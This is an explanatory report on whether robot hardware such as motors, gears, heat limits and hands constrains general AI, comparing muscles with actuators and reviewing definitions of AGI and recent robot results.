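# Robot Hardware as a Limit on General AI

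## The claim that hardware limits general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about whether such a system would need a robot body, and about whether anyone can yet build a good enough one. AI programs already do much intellectual work, such as mathematics and programming, at or above expert level, while robots struggle with chores that children manage. One explanation is that robots' motors, hands, touch sensors and batteries fall short of muscle, fingers, skin and food. The rival explanation is that the problem lies in the software that controls the robots.

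A strong general-purpose AI model can still be poor at controlling a robot. *CAPEX* (2026), a paper on turning general AI models into robot controllers, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general-purpose models, on a robot in a simulated kitchen. The model had 30 seconds of simulated time to set a mug within 4 centimetres of the right spot at a coffee machine and move its gripper away, and it succeeded in 3 of 20 tries. It moved an object from the counter into a cabinet in 2 of 20. Models built for robots do better, though unevenly. The one in *ZimaBlue* (2026) closed a simulated fridge in 96% of its attempts, loaded a dishwasher in 54%, prepared coffee in 22% and packed identical lunches in 6%.

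Robots have made progress on chores this year, mostly on narrow ones or with help. A machine from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels through an 18-hour shift (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). By the company's count, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's pace. A household robot in Wuhan took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, microwave some chicken and serve it (Shen and Du, 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). A San Francisco company sells house cleaning by humanoid robots (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). A humanoid from Tau Robotics cooked its founder a burger, but a remote human operator guided it, and the video runs at four times normal speed (Edwards, 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*).

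Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in the 1980s, is that tasks people find hard, such as playing chess, are comparatively easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for them. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, traced it to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec argued that evolution explains the difference, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and large parts of the brain have become efficient at it, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it.

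Moravec blamed a lack of computing power more than the body. He complained that batteries, actuators (devices that turn energy into movement, such as geared motors) and frames made mobile robots weigh hundreds of pounds. But he thought that lighter batteries, stronger magnets and composite materials could together give a robot roughly human size, weight, strength and endurance. He estimated that a first useful robot would need about a billion operations per second. Any current phone far exceeds that, yet robots still struggle to handle mugs. Either the body was harder to build than he expected or control needed more than speed, and Moravec's paradox alone doesn't show which.

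The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting, so the examples that remain fit the paradox. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012. This is a good objection to using the paradox as a forecast, but it does less to counter the observation that robots are bad at housework. Narayanan also argues that open-ended reasoning remains unsolved for AI, but this argument has weakened since AI systems began producing research-level mathematics.

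Scarce data may explain the gap better than evolution does. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by engineers at Physical Intelligence, which trains AI models to control robots, notes that language models learn from what people write down. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words. If scarce data is the cause, the gap should shrink as companies record more robot experience, even if motors don't improve.

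### From sensor to motor and back

Every robot runs the same loop many times a second. When a robot reaches for a mug, its cameras locate the handle and its joint sensors measure the arm's position. The policy, the learned program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, chooses a small movement. Actuators produce that movement, and the body, meaning the frame, joints and fingers, carries the force to the mug. The mug may tip, slide or turn out to be full. The sensors detect the change and the loop starts again. In the simulated kitchen of *CAPEX*, the loop ran 20 times a second. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) describes the same structure, with an action module that carries out decisions through a "physical carrier" and feeds back its progress.

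In the dispute over robots, hardware means a robot's sensors, actuators, body and battery. The sensors include tactile sensors, which measure contact such as pressure or slipping, and sensors for proprioception, the robot's sense of where its limbs are and what forces they exert. Although the computer that runs the policy is ordinarily called hardware too, it belongs with the question of control, because a faster chip may help a robot choose its movements but cannot make its fingers grip harder.

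A robot's sensors, policy and motors work in a loop, so the cause of a failure is rarely obvious. For example, a video of a robot dropping a mug looks the same whether the robot had no sensor that could feel the mug slipping, its policy didn't use the sensor's signal, or the policy reacted correctly but the motors closed the fingers too late.

### Three different claims

People who say that AI needs a body may mean one of three things, and they often support one with evidence for another.

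The **performance claim** is that general AI must be able to do physical tasks, and therefore needs machines that can do them. The first part is a matter of definition, but the second can be tested. It gains support when a robot fails at a task even under teleoperation, where a skilled person controls it remotely in place of its policy. It also gains support when the robot's shape rules out a task. When Physical Intelligence tried household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and no software could have changed that. The claim loses support when the same machine succeeds under better control. The method in *CAPEX* raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the cabinet task from 2 of 20 to 12 of 20 in the same simulated kitchen, so much of the difficulty on that task was due to control.

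The **learning claim** is that a system must interact physically with the world to become intelligent. The 2025 survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence and predicts that systems with rich senses and unlimited chances to explore will gain extensive intellectual abilities. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, Deni Ellis Béchard compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land. Béchard cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models had trained on.

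Neither comparison fully supports the learning claim. The landlocked reader cannot sail but may still be an excellent naval historian. LeCun's figure concerns what children see, so it might support training on video rather than robot experience. Better evidence would be a weakness in AI reasoning that persisted after training on more text and video but disappeared with robot experience. Expert ability across many intellectual fields in a system with no robot experience would be strong evidence against the claim. Even if the claim is true, it may not require advanced hardware. A crude or simulated robot might supply enough experience, and engineers could copy what it learned into a system with no body.

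The **constitutive claim** is that a body is part of what intelligence is. It implies that a system that learned everything through a robot would become less intelligent if it lost the robot, whereas the learning claim implies that it would not. Evidence for the constitutive claim would be a decline in thinking after the body is gone that further training cannot repair. A bodiless system that matched people on every test of understanding would be evidence against it. A defender could reply that such a system merely imitates understanding, but someone who gives that reply to every possible result is proposing a definition rather than making a claim about the world.

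### Definitions of AGI with and without physical tasks

The performance claim depends on how AGI is defined, and the published definitions disagree. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine of them. Most concern cognitive tasks, which the paper takes to mean non-physical ones. An exception is a set of five tests from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of which requires a machine to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This test is a variant of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. OpenAI's charter is harder to classify because it defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which might well include physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to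 include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

In Morris and colleagues' scheme, physical ability makes a system more general but is not a requirement for AGI. A "Competent" AGI has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which it can do without moving anything. Morris and colleagues therefore reject the performance claim, but they leave the learning claim open because they allow that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. One consideration they mention is that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. That is true, but it is not a reason to exclude cooking.

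*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more principled reason. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and aims to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Its test has ten domains worth 10% each, including mathematics, long-term memory, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The psychological theory behind the test covers more. According to a comparison in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory lists 16 broad human abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic (movement-related) and psychomotor ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory domains. They kept vision and hearing but not touch, and the test still measures a little motor skill through how fast and accurately a system can move a mouse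 pointer. Under this definition, a robot's failure to handle objects would not lower its AI's score.

Hendrycks and colleagues account for physical work in a separate category, "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour obsolete. Someone worried about jobs may care more about Replacement AI than about AGI.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind proposal, falls between the two camps. It lists ten mental faculties and includes motor control, such as control of "robotic actuators", as one of several ways to produce an output. It does not cover touch, smell or temperature perception in detail, but it notes that all three could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking.

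Other researchers give the body far more weight. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, the score for generality is

*G* = 0.5 × *C* + 0.5 × *S*

where *C* is the average of a system's scores in several kinds of reasoning and *S* is its score for sensing and movement. Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. A perfect reasoner with no body gets 0.5. So does a machine that moves perfectly and cannot reason at all, which suggests that the equal split reflects a conviction about bodies more than a measurement.

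Wang and Sun (2025) make the strongest form of this claim in *Toward Embodied AGI*. They define embodied AGI as AI with a body that interacts as people do and performs "diverse, open-ended real-world tasks at a human-level proficiency". They set out five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, and each level adds a requirement for the body.

| Level | What the robot can do | What the body must add |
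|---|---|---|
| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping objects | Robustness |
| L2 | Sequences of simpler actions, from a fixed set of skills | Responsiveness |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, but not reliably new ones | A full range of senses, with touch and proprioception optional |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never met | Accuracy |
| L5 | Almost anything people need in daily life | Safety mechanisms |

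Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. The four obstacles they name are models that handle too few kinds of input and output, weak human-like cognition, slow reactions and poor generalization to new tasks. They do not put hardware first, and they leave touch optional at L3. A person can therefore accept their definition, agree that general AI must do housework, and still think that software is what is missing.

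### Directing human hands

Even if physical tasks count toward general AI, an AI might not need a robot to do them, because it could tell people what to do. For example, it could watch a pan through a camera worn by a chef and tell the chef through an earpiece when to lower the heat or turn the fish. Human managers get physical work done by directing others every day, and people don't generally consider them less intelligent for it.

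But the chef contributes much of the skill. The AI chooses the next step, while the chef sees and feels what is happening and adjusts dozens of times for each spoken instruction. Skill is also hard to convey in words. Physical Intelligence gives the examples of violin playing and swimming, where even an expert's instructions give a student little more than a starting point. With the same AI giving instructions, a trained chef would cook a fine dinner and a beginner would burn it, entirely because of their difference in skill.

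Whether an AI that advises a chef is doing physical work depends on whether the chef counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI together with its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Treating a chef as a tool stretches this approach much further. The chef case shows that an AI can have all the knowledge a cook needs and can have a large effect on the physical world without a robot, but not that it can cook without a human cook. However good its advice becomes, the number of dinners still depends on the number of people cooking.

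A bottleneck is a part of a system that must improve before improvements to the other parts yield more than a little. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with an engine held back by its weakest components. If a robot takes ten minutes to make a sandwich, with one minute spent deciding and nine spent moving, a policy that decides instantly saves one minute, while arms that move twice as fast save four and a half.

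Calling hardware the bottleneck is therefore a stronger claim than saying that robot hands are worse than human ones. It means that better machines would improve performance a lot, while better policies on today's machines would improve it little. Whether hardware is the bottleneck can differ between tasks, such as folding towels and peeling an orange, and can change over time. Physical Intelligence expects the bottleneck to move from basic physical skills towards higher-level training as robots improve.

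Testing whether hardware is the bottleneck is difficult because a robot's body and policy depend on each other, so engineers cannot change one part and leave the rest alone. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the engineer Wai-keung Fung explains that physical skills do not install like an app. A robot arm fixed to a table can reach forward without losing its balance, whereas a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling over. For the same reason, a robot with a better hand may do worse at first, until someone has trained a policy to use it. Anyone who compared the two hands too early would conclude that the old one had not limited the robot.

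## Force, speed and heat in muscles and motors

Engineers can test an actuator without a control policy by bolting it to a bench and measuring its torque, its speed, and how long it runs before overheating. Robots do better on these measures than their clumsiness suggests. Motors with suitable gears can match the strength and speed of a human arm, and one South Korean laboratory has built an arm that does. Motors compare less well with muscle in how gently they meet an obstacle and how easily they fit into a small space.

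### How a muscle pulls and a motor turns

A muscle contains strands of two proteins lying side by side. When a nerve signal arrives, molecules of one protein, myosin, use the cell's chemical fuel to change shape and ratchet along the other, which shortens the muscle. A muscle can pull but not push, so a joint needs muscles in opposing pairs. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it. The faster a muscle shortens, the weaker its pull, so its power (force times speed) peaks at about a third of its top speed, as Burden (2024) notes in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*.

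An electric motor works because a magnetic field pushes sideways on a wire carrying current. Coils and magnets surround a shaft so that these forces all turn the rotor, the part that spins, in the same direction. The resulting torque, or turning force, is proportional to the current. Engineers measure torque in newton metres (Nm), and one Nm is roughly the torque needed to hold up a 100-gram weight at the end of a metre-long stick. A motor turns equally well in both directions, and with enough voltage it can maintain its torque as it speeds up.

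Without gears, a motor spins too fast and produces too little torque for a joint. Motors that drive a joint directly produce about 14 to 25 Nm per kilogram in Burden's figures, while the muscles that bend a human elbow produce about 133.

### What gears give and what they cost

Gears trade speed for torque. The gear ratio, *N*, is how many times the motor turns for each turn of the joint:

joint torque = *N* × motor torque × efficiency

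joint speed = motor speed ÷ *N*

A good example is the humanoid arm in *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST in South Korea. Each of the four actuators that move its shoulder and elbow weighs 1.5 kg and has a gear ratio of 22:1. It can briefly produce 180 Nm, and with no load it turns at 12.8 radians (about two full turns) per second. Given these figures, the motor inside must spin at up to about 2,700 revolutions per minute and, with gears that are about 90% efficient, produce at most about 9 Nm. At a ratio of 100:1, the same motor could in theory deliver more than 800 Nm, if the gears could withstand it. But its top speed would fall to 2.8 radians per second, less than a third of the speed Kim and colleagues take as the target for a human shoulder.

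Gears also make the rotor feel heavier. Anyone who pushes on the joint has to spin up the rotor as well, and its resistance to acceleration, measured at the joint, is the reflected inertia:

reflected inertia = rotor inertia × *N*²

The gear ratio *N* is squared because the rotor must accelerate *N* times as much as the joint, while only 1/*N* of the torque from a push on the joint reaches the rotor.

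A shoulder actuator in the RAIPAL arm has a reflected inertia of 0.0576 kg m² at a gear ratio of 22:1. Reflected inertia rises with the square of the gear ratio, so the same rotor, whose own inertia is about 0.00012 kg m², would reflect about 1.19 kg m² at 100:1. By comparison, a straight human arm has an inertia of about 0.60 kg m² around the shoulder, based on the masses and lengths that Kim and colleagues use for a man of 80 kg and 1.80 m and treating the upper arm, forearm and hand as uniform rods. The rotor would make such an arm about 10% harder to start or stop at 22:1, and three times as hard at 100:1.

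The difference matters most when the arm hits something. Suppose the arm swings stiffly from the shoulder and its outstretched hand strikes a door frame. The worst of the impact is over before a controller can do much, so the blow depends on the inertia already in motion. A human arm, or one with the 22:1 gears, hits the frame like a 1 kg object, while an arm with the 100:1 gears hits it like an object of nearly 3 kg moving at the same speed. High reflected inertia also makes delicate work harder. When a key catches on the edge of a lock, a light arm gives way and lets the lock guide the key, while an arm with high inertia keeps pushing.

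This comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of high gear ratios because it keeps the same motor. A designer who needed only 180 Nm could choose a smaller motor with a lighter rotor, and the increase would then be less than twentyfold.

Friction in the gears, together with reflected inertia, determines backdrivability, which is how easily an outside force can move a joint against its motor and gears. When Kim and colleagues drove their gearbox backwards, from the joint towards the motor, it transmitted about 84% of the power. They also found a trade-off in how tightly the gears mesh. As the gears wore in, friction fell, but the play between the teeth grew, which makes a joint less precise.

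One remedy is to use different gear ratios in different places. The actuators in the RAIPAL forearm have a ratio of only 7.33:1 and reflect about a hundredth of the inertia of those in the upper arm, so the wrist can move quickly but is much weaker. At the elbow, a linkage changes the effective ratio with the joint angle, from about 12:1 when the arm is nearly straight to about 19:1 when it is bent. Human elbows are similarly stronger when bent and faster when extended.

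Another remedy is a series spring, which sits between the gears and the joint. In a collision the spring compresses first and briefly shields the limb from the rotor. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, conclude that high-ratio gears combined with such springs let motors match muscle in torque per kilogram while still yielding to outside forces. An MIT powered ankle with a leaf spring reaches 164 Nm per kilogram. But the spring also slows the response, because the motor has to compress or release it before the force at the joint changes.

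Animals also have series springs, in their tendons. Madden (2007), in *Mobile Robots*, reports that stretching tendons and muscles, along with the bending foot, absorb more than half of the energy in a running stride. Madden calculates that without that help, a sprinting robot the size of Honda's 54 kg ASIMO would need 6.5 kg of motor and gears at each ankle. Even with muscle instead of motors, each ankle would need 2.3 kg, the equivalent of a very large calf.

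### Heat limits how long a motor can push

A spinning electric motor can turn more than 90% of its electrical energy into movement, while muscle manages about 30%. Motors can still overheat, because a motor holding a bag of shopping motionless at arm's length does no mechanical work and turns all the electricity it draws into heat. This heat grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat.

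For this reason a motor has two torque limits. Peak torque is what it can produce briefly, and continuous torque is what it can hold indefinitely without overheating. Kim and colleagues ran a steady current through each joint of their arm, recorded its temperature, and fitted this equation:

*T*(*t*) = *T*ₐ + *PR*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/*RC*))

Here *T*ₐ is the temperature of the surrounding air and *P* is the heat produced, in watts. *C* is the energy needed to warm the actuator by one degree, and *R* is its final temperature rise above the air, in degrees per watt. At first the heat stays in the metal and the temperature climbs steadily. As the actuator gets hotter, it loses more heat to the air, and it eventually settles *PR* degrees above the air temperature.

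For the joint that swings the arm forwards and backwards, *R* is 1.09 and *C* is about 763. With 40 W of heat, that actuator would end up about 44 °C hotter than the room, with most of the rise in the first 14 minutes. Kim and colleagues set the temperature limit at 80 °C and give this joint a continuous torque of about 64 Nm. Its peak torque is 180 Nm, nearly three times as high, but this produces roughly eight times the heat and can be held for only 26 seconds.

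Near peak torque, heat builds up in the coils faster than it can spread into the casing, and a simpler rule applies, in which the time an actuator can hold a torque is inversely proportional to the square of that torque. By that rule, an actuator at half its peak torque would last four times as long as at its peak, or 104 seconds.

Continuous torque also depends on what surrounds the motor. The other three upper-arm joints use identical actuators but can hold only 47 to 56 Nm, because the parts attached to them carry away less heat. The RAIPAL arm has no fans and sheds heat through its own frame. Active cooling can roughly double a motor's power, according to Madden, who suggested that robots might sweat. A robot using a kilowatt would need to evaporate just over 1.5 litres of water an hour.

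Muscles have an even wider gap than motors between what they can do briefly and what they can sustain. On the endurance curve that Kim and colleagues use as their human standard, a person can sustain a load indefinitely only if it is below 15% of their maximum, while the motor in the example can sustain 36% of its own. Even 15% may be too high for people. Holding an empty arm straight out takes about 13 Nm, or 11% of the maximum the paper assumes for the shoulder, so the curve implies that a person could do it all day, which people can't. Kim and colleagues calculate that their robot arm can hold nearly every load for longer than the curve gives for a person.

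### An arm built to human measurements

Designers usually size a robot arm to exert a given force anywhere within its reach, which tends to produce arms that are either strong and slow or fast and weak. Kim and colleagues instead started from measurements of how men's arms perform. For each joint, they took the average plus one standard deviation, a level that about one man in six exceeds.

For the shoulder, this gave a torque of 115 Nm. Subtracting the 12.8 Nm needed to support the arm's own weight and dividing by a reach of 0.79 m leaves a force of 129 newtons at the hand, about the weight of 13 kg. The table lists the target for each joint and what the robot arm can do.

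| Movement | Target force (N) | Arm's force (N) | Target speed (rad/s) | Arm's speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder, forwards and backwards | 129 | 287 | 9 | 12.8 |
| Shoulder, out to the side | 153 | 248 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Shoulder, rotation | 145 | 502 | 12 | 12.8 |
| Elbow, bending | 171 | 255 | 22 | 24.1 |
| Forearm, turning the palm | 84 | 89.3 | 23 | 89.7 |
| Wrist, bending | 79 | 78.6 | 40 | 89.7 |
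| Wrist, side to side | 58 | 160.7 | 20 | 89.7 |

The arm misses one target, by less than a newton. But the speed columns make the arm look better than it is, because its speeds match those of unloaded actuators, while the human speeds are based on the peak joint speeds of young men in sports movements, whose joints had to move the weight of their limbs.

The demonstrations are better evidence. In one, the arm moved a 20 kg load for 60 seconds, including in an extended pose. In another, a pair of arms moved 5 kg each for 25 minutes without overheating. In a throwing motion, the end of the arm reached 20.6 metres per second (74 km/h), about 130% of the human average the researchers used for comparison. The arm also drove ten nails with seven hammer blows each. Such impacts can damage gears, and each blow absorbed about 32 joules of the arm's energy, but the researchers saw no damage after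 all 70 blows.

RAIPAL is new in combining strength and speed in one arm, though other arms beat it on single measures. AthenaZero, from the Robotics and AI Institute, throws at 31 metres per second with help from its torso, but its peak payload is 3 kg.

It is still a laboratory arm. The researchers scripted every movement in advance and started the nails in the wood themselves. The arm ends at the wrist, and nobody has yet built it into a complete humanoid. Seventy hammer blows are also too few to show much about how the gears would wear over a few years of work. At 8.9 kg, the arm weighs more than twice as much as the 4 kg human arm in the researchers' model, although the comparison is a little unfair because much of the muscle that moves a human shoulder is in the chest and back.

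Even so, the result suggests that weak arms aren't why robots struggle with chores. Setting down a mug or packing a lunch takes a small fraction of the force that this arm can exert indefinitely. If hardware limits robots in such tasks, the problem is probably in the hand and its sensors.

### Two conflicting comparisons of power

Published comparisons disagree about whether muscles or motors are more powerful for their weight. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) lists natural muscle at about 500 watts per kilogram and ordinary direct-current (DC) motors at about 100. Burden and colleagues find that the peak performance of motors exceeds that of muscle "by one or more orders of magnitude", or at least tenfold. The two ratios measure different things, and neither describes a motor in a working joint.

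Fabisch and colleagues take their figures from Huber, Fleck and Ashby's 1997 study, *The selection of mechanical actuators based on performance indices*. Their muscle figure matches the study, which estimates about 500,000 watts per cubic metre in sustained, repeated movement, or about 500 watts per kilogram, since muscle is about as dense as water. The origin of their motor figure is unclear, because the study covers only actuators that move in a straight line and explicitly excludes rotary motors. The closest device it includes is the moving-coil transducer, the mechanism that drives a loudspeaker, which produces roughly 70 to 290 watts per kilogram. The figure of 100 may come from there, but a loudspeaker coil is a poor guide to the performance of a modern robot motor.

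The tenfold advantage for motors has a different weakness, which is that the motor and muscle figures measure different things. Burden and colleagues define their measure as average power over a stride divided by the weight of the actuator and its transmission (gears). But the motors in their supplement that reach 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram have no gears, and the numbers are the "maximum" values that manufacturers and researchers quote. The muscle figures are averages over a whole cycle, including the half in which the muscle lengthens again and contributes nothing. The three motors in the supplement with both a transmission and a series spring reach 94, 329 and 426 watts per kilogram.

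| Actuator | Watts per kg | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle, Huber and colleagues | about 500 | Sustained cycling, estimated for muscle in general |
| Quail flight muscle, Burden | 350 | Average over a cycle, the highest in the list |
| Human knee muscles, Burden | 117 | Pedalling for 5 to 10 minutes |
| Fast mammal muscle, Madden | about 300 | Peak |
| Bare motors, Burden | 1,000–10,000 | Maximum, without gears |
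| Bare motors, Madden | up to 300 | Continuous, uncooled, in 2007 |
| Motors with gears, Madden | about 150 | Continuous, uncooled, in 2007 |
| Motors with transmission and spring, Burden | 94–426 | Maximum |

A motor with the gears it needs to move a joint roughly matches muscle. The three complete actuators range from slightly below the human knee muscles to nearly four times their level, but the actuator figures are maximums, while the muscle figure comes from several minutes of pedalling. Huber and colleagues advise treating actuators within about a factor of ten of each other as competitors for the same job, because good design can close a gap of that size, and muscles and motors fall within that range.

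The upper-arm actuator in RAIPAL has a peak torque per kilogram similar to that of human elbow muscles. It reaches 120 Nm per kilogram at its peak and about 43 continuously in the best-cooled joint. Burden lists 100 for the muscles that straighten the elbow and 133 for those that bend it, also during brief maximum efforts.

### Why peak figures mislead

The RAIPAL actuator can produce 180 Nm of torque and reach 12.8 radians per second, but not at the same time. It reaches that speed only with no load, and it can hold that torque for less than half a minute. A specification sheet that listed only the two figures would be accurate but could mislead a buyer. In *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, Sunbeam (2025) argues that claims of "human-level" strength mean little unless they specify the joint's angle, its speed and how long it must sustain the effort. Sunbeam proposes replacing such claims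 with a Human-Level Actuation Score.

The score starts from the way people use a joint in a particular task. In walking, for example, the ankle does most of its useful work while the toes push off, at 8 to 12 radians per second and within about 25 degrees of movement. Climbing stairs demands something quite different of the knee, which supports the body while turning at less than 2 radians per second. For each task, Sunbeam divides the joint's movement into a grid of angles and speeds. A robot passes at a point on the grid if it matches both human torque and human power there, and each point counts in proportion to the work that people do at it. A robot ankle that is enormously strong when standing still gains nothing in the walking test. (Requiring both torque and power is less strict than it sounds. Power is torque times speed, so a joint that matches the torque at a given speed automatically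 matches the power.)

The final score combines this result with five other factors: the joint's range of motion, whether it can move in all the necessary directions, how quickly it can change its torque, its efficiency, and how well it withstands heat. A person scores 1.0 on the tasks used as the standard. Designers often raise the gear ratio to get an impressive torque, but the joint then responds more slowly and often becomes less efficient, so the overall score may fall.

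The proposed score depends on how much weight the tester gives each task and factor, so Sunbeam calls for testers to publish their weights before measuring anything. The test for "continuous-safe" torque is also lenient. A joint only has to hold the torque for 10 seconds while warming by less than 0.5 °C per second, and a motor warming at that rate would go from 20 °C to 80 °C in two minutes. A separate heat test partly makes up for this by repeating the task until the temperature levels off. More importantly, the paper's worked example uses a synthetic robot, so it shows how to calculate the score but not whether robots with higher scores do more useful work.

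### Hydraulics and artificial muscles

Hydraulic actuators pump oil into a cylinder to move a piston. They are very strong for their size. According to Huber and colleagues, a hydraulic cylinder pushes with 20 to 70 megapascals (millions of newtons per square metre), while muscle pulls with 0.1 to 0.4. A hydraulic joint can also hold a load without the heat that builds up in a motor's coils.

Huber and colleagues leave the compressor, valves and cooling system out of the weight of a hydraulic actuator, but a walking robot has to carry them. In BigDog, a four-legged hydraulic robot weighing 109 kg, the engine, pump, heat exchanger and related parts weigh 21.4 kg before any fuel. Madden describes a powered exoskeleton from Berkeley whose complete hydraulic system, including its engine, had about the same power per kilogram as muscle or slightly less. It used three times as much energy to walk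 as a person does, mainly because the pump kept moving oil when the legs needed little power. Hydraulics therefore suit excavators and robots connected to a pump on the floor better than they suit household humanoids.

Some researchers want to replace motors with materials that contract like muscle. Muscle has advantages that measurements of power don't show. It can grow in almost any shape, use some of its fibres while resting others, and keep working when some of them fail. It can also change its stiffness about fivefold. In Madden's example of catching a baseball, a completely stiff arm would bounce the ball out of the glove, and a completely limp one would let it push straight through.

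One of the oldest candidates for artificial muscle is the dielectric elastomer, a thin sheet of rubber with a flexible electrode on each side. When the electrodes carry opposite charges, they attract each other and squeeze the rubber, which spreads sideways. By 2007 these materials could do about 25 times as much work as the same volume of muscle. But they needed more than a thousand volts, and the frame that kept the rubber stretched was so bulky that the complete device did little better than muscle. They lasted for tens of millions of cycles, enough for about a year of eight-hour days at one movement per second, while heart muscle lasts for more than a billion. The materials have since improved, and the best elastomers now exceed skeletal muscle in contraction and power per kilogram. Several other soft actuators, including those driven by compressed air or heat, remain far less powerful.

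Good materials have been slow to become working limbs. Burden and colleagues judged in 2024 that artificial muscles might offer some of the benefits of real ones but had an "equally diverse set of limitations" compared with motors. That year, researchers demonstrated a robotic leg that hops on electro-hydraulic muscles, oil-filled plastic pouches that contract when a voltage pulls their electrodes together. According to Nanowerk's *Artificial muscles propel a robotic leg to walk and jump*, Robert Katzschmann, a roboticist who worked on the leg, considers the system limited compared with walking robots that have electric motors. The leg was attached to a rod, jumped in circles and could not move freely. He sees more promise for such muscles in grippers, which have to adjust their movements to hold a ball, an egg or a tomato.

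## Fitting strength and movement into a robot hand

A human arm has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, from shoulder to wrist. The hand has about three times as many and weighs roughly half a kilogram. Engineers can match a human arm with actuators that weigh 1.5 kg each, but a palm has no room for twenty motors strong enough to be useful.

### The human hand as a machine

Each finger has four degrees of freedom. Three joints bend it, and the knuckle also lets it swing sideways. The thumb also has four, two from the saddle-shaped joint at its base and one from each of its two hinges. That makes 20 for the whole hand. Fabisch and colleagues also give a count of 24, which includes the small movements that hollow the palm.

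More than 30 muscles move the hand. The largest are in the forearm and pull on the bones through tendons that cross the wrist, which keeps the fingers thin and light. Smaller muscles inside the hand spread the fingers and help bend them one at a time. Together, these muscles let one in ten men aged 25 to 29 grip with more than 662 newtons, about the weight of 67 kg.

Human fingers are less independent than they look. One forearm muscle has four tendons, one for each finger, and bends all three joints of each. When a person bends one finger, its neighbours tend to follow, especially if the finger is pushing hard. A finger's many muscles also can't fully replace one another. Fewer than 5% of the forces an index finger can produce would still be possible no matter which one of its muscles failed.

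The human hand also gives way when something pushes it. A finger's own muscles can bend its last joint backwards by about 5°, but an outside force can bend it by 30°. The soft palm and skin mould themselves around objects and cushion knocks. A rigid robot finger doesn't give, so the force of a knock goes straight into its gears.

### Why twenty motors do not fit

Every extra joint needs a motor, usually gears, a position sensor, electronics to power the motor, wiring, and a way to get rid of heat. A factory arm bolted to the floor can keep its electronics in a cabinet and draw power through thick cables. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*, explains that a humanoid has to carry all of this equipment, and that space is tightest in the hands. Friedrich works for Allegro MicroSystems, which sells chips for such joints, but the space problem is real.

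Shrinking a motor to fit in a robot hand reduces its torque faster than its weight. If an engineer halves every dimension of a motor, the wires are half as long and half as far from the shaft, and they have a quarter of the cross-section to carry current. With the same current per square millimetre, torque falls to a sixteenth (½ × ½ × ¼), while weight falls only to an eighth.

The smaller motor has more surface relative to its volume, so it cools better and can carry about 40% more current per square millimetre without overheating. This recovers some of the lost torque, raising continuous torque to about an eleventh of the original. But the motor also has less metal to absorb heat, so it warms up about twice as fast.

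An adult can pinch with about 70 newtons between thumb and fingertip, according to *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* in Communications of the ACM. If the fingertip is 8 cm from the knuckle, the knuckle has to supply 5.6 Nm. The actuators in the upper part of the RAIPAL arm have a peak torque of 120 Nm per kilogram. At that ratio, an actuator supplying 5.6 Nm would weigh 47 grams. Five of them would weigh about 230 grams, nearly half as much as a human hand, and would move only five of the hand's twenty or more joints. Real finger motors would have to be heavier, because smaller motors produce less torque per kilogram.

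A designer can make up for low torque with a higher gear ratio, but this adds friction and reflected inertia. Heat remains a problem because hands spend much of their time holding things still, and a motor exerting torque heats up even when it isn't turning. Motors packed into a palm also heat each other.

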